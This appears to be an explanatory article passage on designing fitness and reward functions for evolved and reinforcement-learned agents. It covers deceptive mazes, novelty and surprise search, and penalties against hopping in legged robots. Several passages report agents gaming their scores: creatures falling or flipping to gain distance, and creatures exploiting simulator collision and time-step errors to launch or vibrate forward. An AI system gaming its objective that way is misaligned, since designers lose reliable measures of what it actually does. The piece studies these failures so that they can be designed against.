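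A cut-off like this changes which behaviour scores best. Without the cut-off, the detour earns the most points, though it may be hard to find. The cut-off stops even a perfect hand-written controller partway through the detour, so that controller scores no better than one that stays at the wall. A designer who checks the fitness function with a hand-written controller should therefore leave the cut-off on.

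Arza and colleagues found a milder case in a simulation that evolves the bodies and controllers of walking creatures. A creature starts at position 4.67, and its trial ends if its position at frame t is no more than 0.04t. A creature that stands still lasts 117 frames, and one that walks steadily at 0.03 units per frame is cut off at frame 467, even if it could have gone farther. The cut-off therefore changed the task from going as far as possible to going as fast as possible. It was arguably still worthwhile, because evolution could test 10 to 100 times as many creatures and produced good ones in about half an hour instead of three hours.

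Cut-offs can also do harm when the score consists of penalties. Arza and colleagues give the example of a controller that has to swing a pendulum upright and loses up to 16.27 points per step until it does. In a 1,000-step trial, a fairly good controller that loses an average of 5 points per step would score −5,000. One that does nothing would lose the maximum every step, but would score −1,627 if a cut-off ended its trial after 100 steps. Evolution would then favour controllers that get cut off quickly. Adding a large enough constant to make every step's score positive removes this advantage.

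Arza and colleagues designed a more general cut-off that uses only the score. When scores rise over time, it ends a trial if the controller's current score is lower than the best controller so far had at an earlier point in its own trial, set by a fixed delay. Of the delays they tested, 20% of the trial length worked best overall. With no delay, the method usually did worse than no cut-off, because it ended the trials of good controllers that had briefly fallen behind. Arza and colleagues expect the method to work poorly in mazes scored by straight-line distance to the exit, where it could end the trials of controllers on the right path.

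## A maze in which getting closer leads to a dead end

Straight-line distance to the goal can mislead evolution even when every trial runs to its full length. In *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, Lehman and Stanley (2008) evolved simulated robots to drive through two mazes and compared two ways of scoring them. The first rewarded robots for ending closer to the goal, and the second rewarded them for ending where few others had, regardless of where the goal was. On the harder maze, the first score produced a successful robot in 3 of 40 runs and the second in 39.

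Lehman and Stanley concluded that some problems are best solved by ignoring the objective, and they tested the idea further in *Abandoning Objectives*. Later experiments confirm the result but support a narrower conclusion, because a fitness function that measured progress along the actual route through the maze, instead of in a straight line, worked about as well as ignoring the objective.

### The robot and the two maps

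The robot has six rangefinders that measure the distance to the nearest wall and four sensors that detect the goal's direction. Its neural network has two outputs, one for turning and one for driving forward or backward. A trial lasts 400 time steps, which leaves little time for wandering. The robot succeeds if it finishes within 5 units of the goal.

On the medium map, dead ends lie beside the route and the robot has to weave past them. On the hard map, a dead end leads close to the goal, while the real route first takes the robot much further away. In *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence*, Gravina, Liapis and Yannakakis (2017) used the same maps and reported a shortest route of 240 units on the medium map and 360 on the hard one.

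Lehman and Stanley evolved the networks with NEAT, using a population of 250 and up to 250,000 trials per run. The distance-based fitness was

f = 300 − d

where d is the straight-line distance between the robot's final position and the goal. The 300 only keeps scores positive. Giving credit at every step and subtracting it for retreats would have ranked the robots in the same order.

A robot that reaches the goal scores at least 295, and all other robots score less than that. The fitness function therefore ranks reaching the goal first, so any failure means the search did not find the highest-scoring behaviour.

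### How selection loses the route

When Gravina and colleagues ran distance-based evolution on the hard map, the best score rose to about 260 almost immediately and then stopped improving. A score of 260 means the robot is 40 units from the goal, and these robots were in a dead end. The following sequence, in which every score except 260 is invented, shows why they stayed there.

1. Most of the first robots hit a wall near the start. They end about 150 units from the goal and score 150.
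2. A mutation sends one robot into the dead end. It scores 260 and leaves many offspring, most of which drive to the same place.
3. Another mutation makes a robot turn the other way, onto the real route. It crashes at the first bend, 170 units from the goal, and scores 130.
4. Selection discards this robot, and with it the only network that had made the right turn.
5. A later robot that gets past the first bend scores 160 and disappears too. To survive, a robot on the real route would have to get within 40 units of the goal at the first attempt.

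NEAT's species don't reliably prevent this. They protect networks with unusual connections, but a robot that turns the right way may have almost the same network as one that turns the wrong way. Within each species, selection still favors the robots closer to the goal.

A fitness function is deceptive when improving the score leads the search away from the behaviours that would reach the goal. In Goldberg's original 1987 definition, a problem was deceptive if combining good small parts did not lead to the best whole. Lehman and Stanley use a looser test: a problem is deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm won't solve it in a reasonable time. By that test, whether a maze is deceptive depends partly on how long the experimenter lets the search run. On the medium map, distance-based evolution succeeded in all 40 of Lehman and Stanley's runs. Gravina and colleagues stopped after 75,000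 trials, and 29 of their 100 runs failed.

### Rewarding robots for ending somewhere new

Novelty search replaces fitness with a measure of how unusual a behaviour is:

ρ(x) = [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)] / k

Here x is the behaviour of the robot being scored, and μ₁ to μₖ are the k behaviours most similar to it. Lehman and Stanley set k to 15 and described each behaviour by the robot's final position alone. A robot's novelty is therefore its average distance from the 15 nearest places where other robots have ended. (The 2011 paper squares the distances.)

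Suppose a robot in the dead end is on average 2 units from its 15 nearest neighbours, so it scores 2. The robot that crashed at the first bend of the real route is on average 30 units from its 15 nearest neighbours, so it scores 30 and reproduces, although it ended further from the goal. Once its offspring crowd around that bend, ending there is no longer novel, and a robot has to get past the bend to score well.

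Without a record of earlier behaviours, robots could earn credit for returning to places the population had abandoned. Novelty search therefore compares each robot's behaviour with an archive of earlier ones as well as with the current population. A behaviour enters the archive if its novelty exceeds a threshold, which starts at 3. The threshold falls by 5% if 2,500 trials pass without a new entry and rises by 20% if more than four behaviours enter in that time. Every behaviour also has a 0.1% chance of entering regardless of its novelty.

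Novelty takes longer to calculate as the archive grows, but the archive's size can be limited. When Lehman and Stanley kept only the 250 most recent entries, all 40 runs on the hard map succeeded.

Lehman and Stanley also tested random selection, to check that novelty search did more than try things at random. The table shows how many runs succeeded and, where they reported it, the average number of trials the successful runs needed.

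| Selection by | Medium map | Hard map |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distance to the goal | 40 of 40 (56,334 trials) | 3 of 40 |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 (18,274 trials) | 39 of 40 (35,109 trials) |
| Random choice | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

On the medium map, rewarding agents for getting closer to the goal was slower than rewarding novelty but clearly better than chance. On the hard map, it was no better than chance.

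### Giving credit along the real route

Lehman and Stanley argued that the fault lay in pursuing the objective, since NEAT solved the hard map easily once they removed it. But they had tested only one way of measuring progress toward the objective. Woolley and Stanley (2013), in *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*, tested another. They placed invisible waypoints along the route and used the fitness function

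f = n + (1 − d)

where n is the number of waypoints the robot has reached and d is its distance to the next one, as a fraction of the gap between the two. A robot that starts along the real route now scores more than one in the dead end.

On the hard map, evolution with waypoints needed 26,954 trials on average, and novelty search needed 33,320. On the medium map, the averages were 22,594 and 22,116. The two methods performed about equally, given how widely the runs varied. Evolution guided by straight-line distance again did badly, solving the hard map in only 4 of 30 runs. Since evolution toward the same goal worked with waypoints, the goal was not the obstacle.

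Lehman and Stanley reasonably reply that a designer who can place waypoints already knows the route. The route is easy to find in a maze seen from above, but for most difficult tasks nobody knows which intermediate behaviours lead to success. Novelty search doesn't require that knowledge.

Woolley and Stanley also let people guide the search. Six volunteers looked at the paths of a few robots, picked promising ones and chose whether to breed from them directly, start a novelty search from them or optimise them for distance. On the hard map they needed 7,481 trials on average, made about 32 choices and finished in under seven minutes. The volunteers could see the maze and could restart if they got stuck. Seeing the route doesn't fully explain their result, because the waypoint method also encoded the route and took more than three times as many trials. Woolley and Stanley suggest that people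 noticed warning signs that are hard to put into a formula, such as a robot that reaches the right corridor only by looping back on itself.

### What novelty search needs to know

Novelty search still relies on the designer to decide what counts as a different behaviour. Final position is a good measure for a maze because success means reaching a position. If the measure had been the robot's average speed, evolution could have produced every speed from slow to fast without leaving the first corridor.

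Lehman and Stanley tried several other measures of behaviour on the hard map. Recording the robot's position 200 times during the trial, which describes each behaviour with 400 numbers instead of two, made no significant difference. They also laid a grid over the map and treated all robots that ended in the same square as identical. A four-by-four grid, which distinguishes only 16 behaviours, gave the worst result, but evolution still needed only about three times as many trials as before.

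Describing each behaviour by its distance to the goal did serious harm. The search then rewarded unusual distances, and only 11 of 40 runs succeeded. This measure treats all positions at the same distance from the goal as identical. Once robots have filled a dead end 40 units from the goal, a robot that reaches a point on the real route at the same distance gets no credit for it.

Lehman and Stanley considered their comparison of novelty search with distance-based fitness fair because both scores used only the robot's final position. But distance-based fitness reduced that position to one number, while novelty search kept both coordinates. When novelty search used the same single number, its successes fell from 39 to 11, still more than the 3 for distance-based fitness. Much of its advantage therefore seems to have come from the extra information about where each robot ended.

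Novelty search also depended on the maze's outer walls, which kept the number of possible behaviours small. Lehman and Stanley removed two of these walls, so that robots could drive out into empty space, and ran each method 100 times. Novelty search succeeded in 5 runs and distance-based evolution in 2, which is too small a difference to favour either. Outside the maze, a robot can always end somewhere new by driving off at a slightly different angle, without learning to avoid walls. Inside the closed maze, robots soon reach all the easy places, and then have to get around the next corner to end somewhere new.

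Novelty search does not reward improvements to a solution it has already found. A robot that reaches the goal more smoothly than an earlier one ends in the same place, so it earns no extra credit. Lehman and Stanley suggested using novelty search to find a rough solution and then an ordinary fitness function to refine it.

### Surprise and scattered rewards

Novelty search rewards robots for ending up far from places that earlier robots have reached. Gravina and colleagues proposed surprise search, which rewards them for ending up far from where it predicts the next robots will go. It groups the final positions of the last two generations into clusters and predicts that each cluster will keep moving in the same direction at the same speed. If the centre of a cluster moved from 10 to 15 units along a corridor, the predicted position is 20. A robot's score is its distance from the nearest one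 or two predictions. If 20 were the only prediction, a robot that went back to 10 would score 10, whereas novelty search would give it little credit because earlier robots had already been there.

Gravina and colleagues added two mazes with longer routes. Surprise search solved both more often than novelty search, but they had tuned it more thoroughly, trying about 24 combinations of settings for surprise search on each maze and six settings for novelty search. A fairer test used 60 randomly generated mazes with the settings fixed in advance. Surprise search succeeded more often than novelty search on 40% of these mazes and less often on 8%.

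Gravina and colleagues don't know why it works better, but they suggest that returning to old places helps because later robots, with different and often larger networks, may find a way forward from there.

The random mazes also give some idea of how often distance to the goal is misleading. Novelty search succeeded more often than distance-based evolution on 40% of them, less often on 15%, and equally often on the rest. Lehman and Stanley designed their own mazes to have tempting dead ends, so the results from those mazes exaggerate how badly distance does in mazes generally.

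Herel, Zogatova and colleagues (2022), in *Emergence of Novelty in Evolutionary Algorithms*, got similar results with a simple reward for exploration. Their method, Sugar Search, scatters rewards at random over the map, and only the first agent to reach a reward collects it. This encourages agents to spread out rather than follow each other, without an archive or any comparison between behaviours.

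The table compares these methods on the harder maps. Each row combines results from one set of experiments. The two groups used different robots and mazes, so the rows can't be compared with each other.

| Map | Distance to the goal | Novelty search | New method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gravina and colleagues, very hard | 0 of 100 | 85 | 99 (surprise search) |
| Gravina and colleagues, extremely hard | 0 of 100 | 48 | 67 (surprise search) |
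| Herel and colleagues, hard | 0 of 50 | 23 | 35 (Sugar Search) |
| Herel and colleagues, super-hard | 0 of 50 | 14 | 24 (Sugar Search) |

All three of Herel and colleagues' methods solved the medium map in all 50 runs. Distance-based evolution took 17.6 generations on average, or about 4,400 trials, compared with 56,334 trials in Lehman and Stanley's experiment. Herel and colleagues used a simpler robot, which moved up, down, left or right, and replaced NEAT with a fixed-size network. These changes made the medium map easy for every method, but distance-based evolution still never solved the hard map.

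Herel and colleagues also tried mixing the two kinds of credit:

score = α × distance credit + (1 − α) × rewards collected

With equal weights, successful runs on the hard map took an average of 122 generations instead of 153, but fewer runs succeeded (30 instead of 35). With three-quarters of the weight on distance, only 26 succeeded. Credit for getting closer speeds up a search that is already on the right route, but it also makes the search less likely to find that route.

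Like Zipor's bots, these agents always faced the same course, so they could have memorised it. Herel and colleagues tested this by removing all the sensors and giving the network only a counter. Evolution still solved the hard map, in about 597 generations, but a blind agent failed completely if it started from a slightly different place. Agents with sensors learned about four times as fast, so they were probably using the sensors, though they may also have memorised some of the course.

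### Splitting one objective into many

Boldi, Ding and Spector (2023), in *Objectives Are All You Need*, still measured distance to the goal but changed how selection used it. They gave a robot credit at each step for getting closer and subtracted credit for moving away. They divided the map into 4, 16 or 64 regions and added up the credit separately for each region.

Their algorithm chooses parents by lexicase selection. For each parent, it puts the regions in a new random order. It keeps only the robots with the most credit in the first region, then the best of those in the second, and so on until one robot is left.

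Suppose one robot drives into a dead end in the upper half of the map, gaining 60 units there and nothing in the lower half. Another starts along the real route, losing 30 units in the upper half and gaining 10 in the lower half. Their totals are 60 and −20, so ordinary selection would discard the second robot. Lexicase selection picks the second robot half the time, when it compares them on the lower half first.

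In a version of Lehman and Stanley's maze, evolution with a single total score never reached the goal. Every variant with several objectives reached it, and did so faster than MAP-Elites, which divides the possible behaviours into a grid and keeps the best controller in each square. Dividing the trial by time instead of by region worked about as well. A designer can divide it by time without a map or the measure of behaviour that novelty search requires.

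Lehman and Stanley advised readers to be willing to abandon their highest goals in order to achieve them. Boldi and colleagues recommend dividing the goals into parts and working on the parts in random order. Their results show that distance to the goal can still be useful on a deceptive map, but not that splitting the objective is better than novelty search, because they compared it only with MAP-Elites, and in just 10 runs.

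### Pairs of trials that push each other apart

Reinforcement learning agents can get stuck in the same dead ends, because an agent that learns from distance to the goal repeats whatever brought it closest. In *Keeping Your Distance*, Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019) addressed this by running trials in pairs. Both trials have the same controller, starting point and goal, but they can differ because the controller chooses its actions partly at random. The place where each trial ends becomes an anti-goal for the other, a place to stay away from.

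A trial that reaches the goal earns 1. Any other trial earns

min(0, distance to the anti-goal − distance to the goal)

The limit of 0 ensures that avoiding the other trial can never be worth as much as reaching the goal.

Suppose a dead end lies 4 metres from the goal. In the table, both trials in the first pair end there. In the second pair, one ends there and the other ends 7 metres from the goal and 5 metres from the dead end.

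| Trial | Reward from distance alone | Reward with an anti-goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Either trial, when both end in the dead end | −4 | −4 |
| The trial in the dead end, when the other ends elsewhere | −4 | 0 |
| The trial that ends elsewhere | −7 | −2 |

Leaving the dead end lowers the reward from −4 to −7 when the reward depends on distance alone, but raises it from −4 to −2 when there is also an anti-goal.

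But the trial that stayed in the dead end gets a still higher reward, 0, and learning from it would draw the agent back there. Trott and colleagues therefore leave the closer trial of each pair out of the learning, unless it reached the goal or the two trials ended within a distance the designer chooses. As the agent gets better at reaching the goal, both trials increasingly earn 1, and the method becomes a plain reward for success.

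Trott and colleagues tested this in a maze where a corridor led toward the goal but ended in a dead end. PPO with a reward based on distance to the goal never reached it in five runs, while PPO with paired trials learned to reach it in all five. They also tried two methods that don't give credit for distance. Hindsight experience replay, which learns from a failed trial by treating the place the agent reached as its goal, succeeded in one run. The other method rewarded the agent for outcomes it could not yet predict, and it also rarely found the goal.

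The next experiment used a simulated four-legged robot in a U-shaped maze. As before, the distance reward failed and paired trials succeeded in every run. With the reward for unpredictable outcomes, the robot reached the goal in two of five runs. With hindsight experience replay, it found the goal in three but did not learn to reach it reliably.

Distance can also mislead when no detour is needed. In a Minecraft task, an agent had to copy a structure by placing and removing blocks, and its distance to the goal was the number of blocks that differed. An untrained agent usually puts a block in the wrong place, which increases the distance. When its reward was based only on distance, the agent stopped placing blocks within about 1,000 trials. With paired trials, it learned to build most structures accurately.

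In a very long U-shaped corridor, almost every point is further from the goal than the dead end is. Paired trials worked there only when Trott and colleagues carefully chose how close together two trials had to end for both to count. The method also requires two trials with the same start and goal, which is simple to arrange in a simulation but can be difficult with a real robot.

### A humanoid that walked into a trap

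*Improving Exploration in Evolution Strategies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Conti, Madhavan and colleagues, 2017) tested whether novelty would help a simulated humanoid, which had a much larger network than the maze robots and a body that was harder to control. The humanoid earned credit for distance travelled in one direction, and a three-walled enclosure stood a short way ahead, with its open side facing the humanoid.

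When they trained it with evolution strategies and scored it on distance alone, the humanoid walked into the enclosure and stayed there in all 10 runs. Conti and colleagues then tried three alternatives:

- Novelty alone, measured by the humanoid's final position, got it around the trap. But progress was slow, because walking backward or sideways earned as much as walking forward.
- An equal mix of novelty and distance did better than either alone.
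- An adaptive mix did best. It began with distance alone, gave more weight to novelty whenever the score stopped improving, and shifted back toward distance when the score rose again.

These three versions also had an advantage unrelated to novelty, because each trained five sets of weights at once while the version scored on distance trained only one. When some of the five walked into the trap, the others earned novelty for going around it. Conti and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say how much of the improvement came from novelty and how much from the extra sets of weights.

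On open ground, where walking was the only difficulty, training on distance alone beat both novelty alone and an equal mix of the two. The adaptive version did about as well as distance alone, so it could deal with a trap without performing much worse when there was none.

When scores stopped rising in Minecraft, Zipor's algorithm made larger mutations. Conti and colleagues' adaptive mix instead changes what the score rewards. They point out that larger random changes to a network often break it rather than produce a new behaviour.

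Results from the Atari game Seaquest show that how quickly the weight changes matters. The player controls a submarine that shoots fish and has to surface for air. When only the game score was rewarded, the submarine sank to the bottom, shot fish until its air ran out and scored a median of 960. When only novelty was rewarded, it learned to surface in all five runs but scored only 1,044.5. The equal mix reached 2,329.7. The adaptive version stayed at 960 because it changed the weight by only 0.05 every 50 generations, so after 200 generations at least 80% of the weight was still on the game score. When Conti and colleagues let the weight change every 10 generations, the adaptive version caught up with the equal mix.

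### Keeping different behaviours and good ones

Most recent work combines novelty with fitness from the start, an approach called quality-diversity. The aim is to find a collection of controllers that behave in many different ways, each performing well for its type of behavior, rather than one best controller. *Quality-Diversity Optimization as Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) traces one line of these methods back to novelty search. That line of methods began by having each controller compete for quality only against others that behave similarly.

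*Dominated Novelty Search* (Bahlous-Boldi, Janmohamed and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a single score. A controller's score is its average distance in behaviour from the k fitter controllers most similar to it. The fittest controller gets an infinite score, so the algorithm never loses it. The others can survive by being fitter than their neighbours or by behaving differently from all the controllers that outperform them.

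In the hard maze, with distance to the goal as fitness, this method would protect the robot that crashed at the first bend. Many robots in the dead end have higher fitness, but they are far from the bend, so the robot there scores well. A robot in the dead end that is slightly worse than those beside it scores close to zero. Unlike plain novelty search, the method also gives a higher score to the better of two robots that end near each other, so it can refine solutions.

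Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues tested the method on a modern version of Lehman and Stanley's maze, among other tasks. It beat MAP-Elites on every version of the maze task, including one that described each behaviour by 30 positions along the robot's path. But the researchers measured how many kinds of behaviour the population covered and how good the controllers were overall, not how often a robot reached the goal, and a population can cover most of a maze without including a robot that reaches it.

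*Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* (2026) counted successful runs. Its method searches for novelty in several deceptive mazes at once and shares discoveries between them. It found more new behaviours than ordinary novelty search or MAP-Elites. Each method had 10 runs per set of mazes, which is enough to show a difference as large as 39 successes against 3, but not to rank methods that nearly always succeed.

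## Walking creatures that fell or jumped instead

The maze robots all had the same body, so evolution could change only how they drove. In 1994 the computer artist and researcher Karl Sims evolved both the bodies and the controllers of simulated creatures made of connected blocks. He scored them on how fast they moved over land. He hoped they would develop legs or slither, but they evolved to be tall and fall over.

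*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects this and 31 other first-hand accounts of evolved behaviour that surprised researchers.

### Falling as a way to travel

Each creature's score was its average speed along the ground over ten simulated seconds. A tall, stiff creature starts with its weight high up, so it gains speed as it topples. Some creatures then somersaulted, which carried them further.

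Suppose a 10-metre pole falls over while its foot stays in place, and a slow walker moves at 0.3 metres per second. The table gives the distance each covers, in metres.

| Point measured | Pole, any trial length | Walker, 10 seconds | Walker, 60 seconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top | 10 | 3 | 18 |
| Centre | 5 | 3 | 18 |
| Foot | 0 | 3 | 18 |

The pole takes about three seconds to fall from a slight lean, and then gains no more distance. In a 10-second trial, the pole beats the walker if the designer measures the pole's top or centre. The walker overtakes the pole's centre after about 17 seconds and its top after about 33. Measuring the foot does not fully fix the problem, because a creature that turned end over end could put its foot 20 metres from where it started.

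The limit on the creatures' height determines whether falling is the best behaviour or only an easy one. A good walker moving at 2 metres per second covers 20 metres in ten seconds, and a falling pole would have to be 40 metres tall for its centre to move as far. If bodies can't exceed 10 metres, walking well scores highest and falling is a local optimum. If height is unlimited, the score is wrong, because a tall enough pole can beat any walker.

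Sims let each creature settle before scoring it. He ran the simulation without friction or muscle forces until the creature's centre of mass stopped sinking, so most tall creatures fell before scoring began. The experimenters who kept their robots' motors off at the start of each trial were also guarding against movement from falling. Settling may not prevent every scored fall, since a tower with a broad base could stay upright and push itself over later.

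He also gave more weight to speeds late in the swimming trials, so that an initial push would count for less. If only the last five seconds of the 10-second trial counted, the pole would score 0 and the slow walker 1.5 metres. In another experiment, two creatures competed for control of a cube, and each started behind a plane that sloped up and away from the cube. A taller creature therefore had to start further back, which removed much of the advantage it could gain by falling forward.

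### Jumping without leaving the ground

Peter Krcah later used a different simulator to breed creatures that jumped as high as possible. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Most of the resulting creatures were about 15 cm tall and jumped about 7 cm off the ground. But some runs produced a tall tower that scored well without moving, because its centre of gravity was already high.

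Krcah then scored creatures by the greatest height reached by the block that had started closest to the ground, so a motionless tower now scored nothing. Some creatures scored nearly ten times as high as before. They were also extremely tall, each with a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. Each creature kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, and the foot swung up as the body turned over.

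The next table compares these two rules with one that Sims used for jumping, which tracks the height of whichever part is lowest at each moment and takes the maximum as the score. All numbers are in centimetres, and all except the small creature's height and jump are invented.

| Creature | Centre of gravity | Block that started lowest | Part that is lowest at the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
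| 200 cm tower, standing still | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 200 cm pole with a heavy head, flipping over | 160 | 150 | 5 |
| 15 cm creature, jumping 7 cm | 14.5 | 7 | 7 |

Only the last rule ranks the real jumper first, because it gives credit only while the whole body is off the ground. But a pole that kicked harder might be horizontal while still high in the air, and would then score well. Letting the creatures settle before the trial would help here too, because the pole would start lying down.

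Sims also tried scoring creatures by the average height of their lowest part over the trial. A creature that kept jumping would then score higher than one that flipped once and lay still.

Some of the early jumps came from errors in the simulated physics, which changing the fitness function would not have corrected. Lehman and colleagues report that Sims's creatures could knock two of their own corners together and trigger an error in the collision code, which threw them into the air. Sims's *Evolved Virtual Creatures* offers a video of outtakes showing the creatures' "unexpected methods of cheating". Lehman and colleagues also describe a later experiment with soft robots, in which the simulator took larger time steps for smaller bodies. Evolution produced robots of only a few cells, whose lowest cells sank into the ground between steps. The simulator pushed these cells back out, which made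 the robots vibrate across the floor. The researchers raised the minimum body size, increased damping at the ground and changed how the simulator chose its time step.

### Why an early lunge can prevent walking

A creature with a fixed body can still gain distance by falling. Lehman and Stanley followed their maze experiments with a simulated two-legged robot that had to walk as far as possible in 15 seconds. It had hips, knees and round feet, but nothing above the hips to help it balance. Its neural network's only two inputs indicated whether each foot was touching the ground. A fall ended the trial, but the robot kept credit for the distance it had covered.

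The fitness function was the square of the distance between the starting and final positions of the robot's centre of mass. For novelty search, they recorded the centre of mass once a second. If the robot fell, they filled in the remaining seconds with the place where it fell. They ran each method 50 times with NEAT.

| Result | Selection for distance | Selection for novelty |
| --- | --- | --- |
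| Average distance of each run's best robot | 2.88 m | 4.04 m |
| Longest distance in any run | 6.8 m | 13.7 m |
| Type of gait | Fewer than four steps in over 40% of runs | Rhythmic in 80% of runs |

Only three of the 50 runs that selected for distance produced a robot that got further than 4 metres.

Random controllers for two-legged robots fall over, and so do nearly all slight variations of them, so early in a run most of the differences in fitness are between falls. Suppose one robot throws itself forward and lands 1.5 metres away, while another swings its legs alternately but topples after half a metre. Fitness is the square of the distance, so the first scores 2.25 and the second 0.25. Selection then removes the alternating gait, which could have led to a walk. Because NEAT gives species offspring in proportion to their fitness, squaring the distance also increases the lunging robot's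 share of offspring.

A lunging robot can travel farther by pushing harder or adding a stumble. To walk, it would have to take a smaller first step and keep its weight over its feet, and it would cover less ground than before until the second and third steps worked. The lunge is therefore a local optimum. Novelty search can keep a robot that falls after half a metre if it falls in a new place or takes a new path there. Once the archive contains many ways of falling immediately, a robot has to stay up longer to do something new.

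Novelty search had more information in this comparison, because it used 15 positions from each trial while the fitness function used only the first and last. Lehman and Stanley argue that a fitness function couldn't have used the other positions without favouring a particular style of walking. They may be right, but extra information also seems to have accounted for much of novelty search's advantage in the maze.

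They also left out the usual aids, such as enforcing symmetry, building in a rhythm or making the task easier at first, because they wanted the problem to be hard. The experiment therefore shows little about how novelty search compares with a carefully designed fitness function. Neither method produced fast walkers. An average of 4.04 metres in 15 seconds is about 0.27 metres per second, slower than the slow walker in the example with the pole.

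### Hopping as an easy way forward

A creature that learns to keep moving may hop instead of walking. Sims's walking score produced some creatures that bounded along fairly fast by raising and lowering arm-like limbs.

Hopping is probably easier to evolve than walking because it needs less coordination. A robot that walks on two legs must alternate them, shift its weight from side to side and balance on one foot while the other swings, whereas a hopping robot can send the same signal to both legs. A single push moves it forward, so even a clumsy first hop earns credit for distance.

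Choi, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion*, saw something similar when they trained a humanoid robot by reinforcement learning. Early in training they tilted gravity by up to 5 degrees, so that the robot could learn as if it were walking down a gentle slope. When told to move slowly backward, it repeatedly left the ground with both feet. Commands to move forward or sideways didn't cause this. They added the penalty

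−w × σ, applied only when both feet are off the ground and the commanded speed is below a threshold

Here w is a fixed weight, and σ falls from 1 to 0 as the tilt is removed. The speed condition lets the robot run, which requires both feet to leave the ground. Because σ reaches zero, the penalty discourages hopping early in training but has no effect in the final stage. Choi and colleagues switched the penalty off in their study of forward walking, where hopping had not been a problem, so that study did not test how well it worked.

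### Penalising vertical speed

A more common approach is to penalise any up-and-down movement of the body. The reward in *CARO* (2026), which trains a four-legged robot, includes these two terms at every step:

exp(−‖commanded velocity − actual velocity‖² / s) − 2v_z²

The first term equals 1 when the horizontal velocities match exactly, and the constant s sets how quickly it falls as they diverge. The variable v_z is the body's vertical speed in metres per second.

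Suppose a robot hops and is in the air for 0.3 seconds at a time. It takes off at about 1.47 metres per second and rises 11 cm. Over the flight, v_z² averages 0.72, a third of its value at take-off, so the penalty averages 1.44 points per step. That is more than the robot can earn by matching its commanded speed perfectly. A walking robot whose body bobs at 0.1 metres per second loses at most 0.02 points per step.

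The weights matter here as much as they did in Zipor's Minecraft score. *Bridge the Gap* (2025), which trains a four-legged robot for ground that moves up and down, uses the same penalty but gives up to 2 points for matching the horizontal velocity. The same hopping robot could still score higher than one that stood still. The penalty would also apply to a robot that stood still while the ground moved it up and down.

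*MPC-Injection* (2026) puts vertical speed inside the reward for matching the command:

4 × exp(−(‖commanded velocity − actual velocity‖² + 2v_z²) / 0.25)

This is equivalent to multiplying the speed reward by a factor that shrinks as the body moves up or down faster, much as the Khepera's score multiplied speed by straightness. The factor is 0.92 at a vertical speed of 0.1 metres per second and 0.14 at 0.5. The robot can lose all of its credit for a step, but this term never becomes negative, however hard the robot jumps.

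Many of these rewards also give credit for time off the ground. In *CARO*, each time a foot lands, the robot scores the number of seconds that foot was in the air minus 0.5, so quick, shuffling steps lose points and long strides gain them. By itself, this would also reward hopping. A robot that kept all four feet in the air for 0.6 seconds would gain 0.4 points on landing. But it would have to take off at 2.9 metres per second, and the penalty on vertical speed would average nearly 6 points per time step during the flight.

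Some robots don't need a penalty for vertical speed. *Flow Policy Gradients for Robot Control* (2026) describes standard training tasks that apply this penalty to two four-legged robots but turn it off for a humanoid called H1. The humanoid tasks have other terms to shape the gait, including penalties for sliding feet and unusual joint positions, and a large penalty for falling.

### Penalising energy

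A designer can also penalise effort and leave the gait to the robot. Kordos, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *LoComposition*, tested this directly by training the same four-legged robot with and without an energy penalty, 12 times each. The penalty was

λ × (|τ₁ω₁| + |τ₂ω₂| + …)

where τ is the torque at a joint and ω is the speed at which the joint turns, so each product is the mechanical power at that joint. The weight λ rose gradually during training. The rest of the reward was for matching the commanded velocity.

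Without the penalty, the robot bounded and spent 22–26% of the time with no feet on the ground. With it, the robot trotted and always had at least one foot down. Its cost of transport, the energy used divided by weight times distance, fell from 1.18 to 0.28. The penalty contains nothing about feet or jumping, but bounding incurred a large one.

The trotting robot used less energy, but it reached an average difficulty level of 3.11 on rough terrain during training, compared with 3.72 for the bounding robot. When Kordos and colleagues varied λ, a heavier penalty produced a gait that used less energy but was less able to cross obstacles.

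On the real robot, however, the trotting controller did better. On a course with two platforms and a ramp, it succeeded in four of five attempts, and the bounding controller failed all five. Kordos and colleagues suspected that a gait with time in the air leaves little room for timing errors. They tested this in simulation by delaying every action by 20 milliseconds. The bounding controller's velocity error rose from 0.17 to 0.47 metres per second, while the trotting controller's rose only from 0.19 to 0.26.

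They also tried to specify the footwork directly, with limits on how long feet stayed in the air and how many touched the ground at once. The robot then kept bounding even with the energy penalty, at a cost of transport of 0.43. A conventional reward, which penalized vertical speed and torque and gave credit for time in the air, led to a cost of transport of 0.64.

But the energy penalty alone was not enough. All the robots that trotted or bounded successfully also had limits on torque, joint speed and body tilt. When Kordos and colleagues removed those limits and kept the penalty, the robot exploited inaccuracies in the simulator, and its cost of transport rose to 1.53.

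Choi and colleagues penalised only positive power, the energy a motor puts into a movement. A robot also has to absorb energy when it lands or steadies its body, and they didn't want to discourage that. At 1 metre per second on level ground, the full method reduced the cost of transport by 9.7%. Without the tilted gravity, the penalty combined with a reward for keeping within a broad range of speeds reduced it by 5.9%. The speed reward alone made no significant difference.

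### When the robot has to jump

Penalties that prevent needless hopping also apply to useful jumps. Suppose a robot trained with *CARO*'s penalty has to raise its body by half a metre to clear an obstacle. It must take off at about 3.1 metres per second and will be in the air for 0.64 seconds. At 50 steps per second, it loses about 209 points for the jump, more than it could earn in four seconds of matching its commanded speed perfectly. If it could walk around the obstacle in less time than that, walking would score better. A robot that is still learning would also lose most of these points on each failed jump, and gain nothing from it.

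Olsen, Pettersen and Alexis (2025), in *Towards Quadrupedal Jumping and Walking for Dynamic Locomotion using Reinforcement Learning*, avoided the conflict by training separate controllers. Their four-legged robot's walking controller loses points for v_z². Its vertical-jump controller has no such penalty, and earns credit when the height of its jump is close to a target. That credit comes only once per jump, so they also estimate the peak as soon as the robot leaves the ground. For a body in free flight at height h, the estimate is

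h + v_z² / 2g

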